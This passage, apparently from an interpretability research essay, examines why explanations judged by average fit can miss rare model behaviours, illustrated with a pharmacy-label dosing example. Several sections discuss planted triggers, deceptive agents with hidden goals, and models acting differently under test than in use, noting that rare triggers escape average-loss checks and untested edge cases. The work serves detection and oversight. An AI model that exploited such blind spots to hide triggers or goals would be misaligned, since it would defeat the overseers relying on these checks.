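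Their guarantees are also about average accuracy, so a bound of 95.31% does not by itself rule out a model failing on every input of some rare kind. The copying step works as described for numbers above about 6, so the explanation itself may fail when all four numbers are lower, which happens on roughly 0.01% of inputs. However, the second proof reaches its total by showing that a model is right on particular inputs, so a researcher could check whether those inputs include the exceptional ones. The method also works for other distributions of inputs, so a proof could target exceptional cases directly.

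### Choosing a level of precision

Vaintrob, a co-author of Greenspan's, argues that people can interpret a neural network only at a chosen level of precision. He raised this so often at one conference that a colleague named it "Dmitry's koan", after the paradoxical sayings of Zen Buddhism. The n-gram model is far too coarse an explanation. At the other extreme, an explanation could try to account for all the noise in the weights, including noise from imperfect data and from the random order of training examples. Useful explanations lie between these extremes, and researchers should state how precise theirs are meant to be.

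Some details that improve predictions on new text may not belong in an explanation, so this criterion doesn't remove the need to choose a level. Vaintrob's example is a quotation from obscure fan fiction that appears on a few dozen web pages. Some copies will be in the training data and others in the test data, so a component that reproduces the quotation improves the test score. He thinks a good explanation could just include the fact that the model stores many such quotations, without describing each one.

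Researchers have a strong reason to ignore some small effects, because describing every stored quotation would take enormous effort and teach them little. But a component that responds to a planted trigger may be used as rarely as a component that stores a quotation. Researchers can safely summarise a group of rarely used components only if their purpose doesn't depend on what each one does.

Vaintrob suggests measuring an explanation's precision by loss. One natural unit is the loss gap between the model and a much stronger one, since an explanation's errors hardly need to be smaller than the model's own. He also proposes deliberately making the model slightly worse by randomly searching for nearby weights that give a chosen higher loss. This should blur components that store a lot of information for little benefit and preserve more general ones. A finding that still holds in the worsened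 model does not depend on the finer details. Vaintrob acknowledges that loss may not be the best measure of precision.

For rare behaviours, a level of precision means little unless the author also says which inputs it applies to. Suppose a model's loss is 0.2 nats higher than a stronger model's. A trigger that changes the loss by 5 nats on one token in a million changes the average loss by 0.000005 nats, which is 40,000 times smaller than the gap between the models. An explanation could therefore omit the trigger and still be accurate to within 0.2 nats on general text, but not on texts that contain the trigger. Vaintrob's approach allows for such cases, since he sees nothing wrong with studying a single narrow behaviour in the original model without first making the model worse.

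### Mapping edge cases

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) questions whether a network has one correct division into parts. Biologists study cells, organs or whole animals depending on what they want to explain, without treating any one level as the true one. Similarly, the best way to divide a network may depend on whether researchers want to control its outputs, understand how it handles new inputs or detect deception.

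Williams and colleagues also think that interpretability researchers make too little use of experiments on behaviour. Many different algorithms can perform equally well on a task, so researchers cannot tell from a good score which one a model uses. They recommend studies that "systematically map unexpected behaviours in edge cases" and look for patterns in how a model fails. Such patterns can distinguish between algorithms that give the same outputs on ordinary inputs.

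Drori tested the pronoun circuits on sentences with two names of the same gender, and many of the circuits did not match the model. A researcher could list such cases before looking for a circuit and then require the circuit to reproduce the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers.

This standard is stricter than average fit, and it takes less work than a proof because it requires only ordinary runs of the model. It also gives the pragmatic approach a way to find new tasks. Its weakness is that people have to think of the edge cases, and few would think to test an arbitrary phrase that an attacker had chosen as a trigger.

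### Whether dangerous circuits would be rare

Effort spent on explaining rarely used components may be misplaced if the most dangerous mechanisms are used often. A commenter raised this possibility when Bushnaq and colleagues announced VPD. The method works best when each part of a model matters on only a small share of tokens, and the commenter suspected that the most important circuits matter on many. The commenter guessed that a circuit for a deceptive character who is trying not to get caught, or for steering a story towards a certain ending, might be used on one token in 10,000 of a model's original training text, but not as rarely as one in 10 million. If later training turned the model into an agent that relied on such a circuit for serious deception, the circuit would be active much more often.

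One of VPD's developers replied that the method can find parts that are used very often. In their model, two parts capture an attention layer's general ability to look back at the previous token, and the model uses both on almost every token. VPD would struggle if a layer had many circuits that were all used on every token. In theory, it should be able to separate two circuits that are each used on most tokens, unless they are always used together. The developer did not know whether it could do this in practice, and did not dispute the commenter's guess about how often dangerous circuits are used.

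The guess is reasonable for any behaviour that requires sustained work. An agent that pursues a hidden goal over a long task has to keep track of the goal, make plans and monitor what others can see, and the circuits for this would be active on many tokens. Researchers would still have to measure these circuits on records of the agent at work, where their average effect could be hundreds of times larger than on the original training text.

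Planted triggers, memorised passages and failures caused by unusual wording need no sustained planning. A dangerous plan may also depend on both common and rare components. Suppose an agent uses the same planning circuits for every task, but one component changes the agent's goal under a particular condition. The planning circuits would be easy to find and would look harmless, since they mostly do useful work, but the component that makes them dangerous might be active once in a million tasks.

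The tests of Sonnet 4.5 show that a behaviour can appear in one setting and not in another, so a circuit that is often active in real use could look unused in every test.

### Choosing between two explanations

Suppose a language model writes instructions for pharmacy labels. When a doctor uses an unusual abbreviation for micrograms, the model usually writes "milligrams", which makes the dose a thousand times too large. The model has to write the unit for such an abbreviation at one in 100,000 tokens in the test data. There it gives "milligrams" a probability of 0.90 and "micrograms" 0.10.

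Researchers have two explanations of the model. The general explanation has a lower average error, measured by KL divergence from the model's predictions, but the dosing explanation reproduces the mistake.

| | General explanation | Dosing explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Average divergence (nats per token) | 0.020 | 0.050 |
| Probability of "milligrams" after the abbreviation | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| Divergence on that token (nats) | 3.82 | 0.002 |

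The general explanation is wrong about the mistake, but this adds only 0.00004 nats to its average of 0.020. Researchers who looked only at average fit would therefore have almost no reason to correct the explanation.

The general explanation is the better choice for someone who wants to know how the model writes ordinary instructions, or which of two methods captures more of its general behaviour. It matches the model more closely on most text, and the dosing mistake matters little for either question.

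If they want to repair the mistake, they should use the dosing explanation, because according to the general one there is almost nothing to repair. They would first have to test the dosing explanation by ablating the components it identifies from the original model, since an explanation can reproduce the mistake through a different mechanism from the model's. If the mistake disappears and other prescriptions stay the same, the dosing explanation's higher average error doesn't matter for this purpose.

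A pharmacy deciding whether to use the model needs to know about other mistakes of this kind, and neither explanation is enough for that. The dosing explanation reproduces a mistake people had already found. The pharmacy would need to test other abbreviations, units and drugs, and estimate how often the model gets a dose wrong across the prescriptions it will receive.
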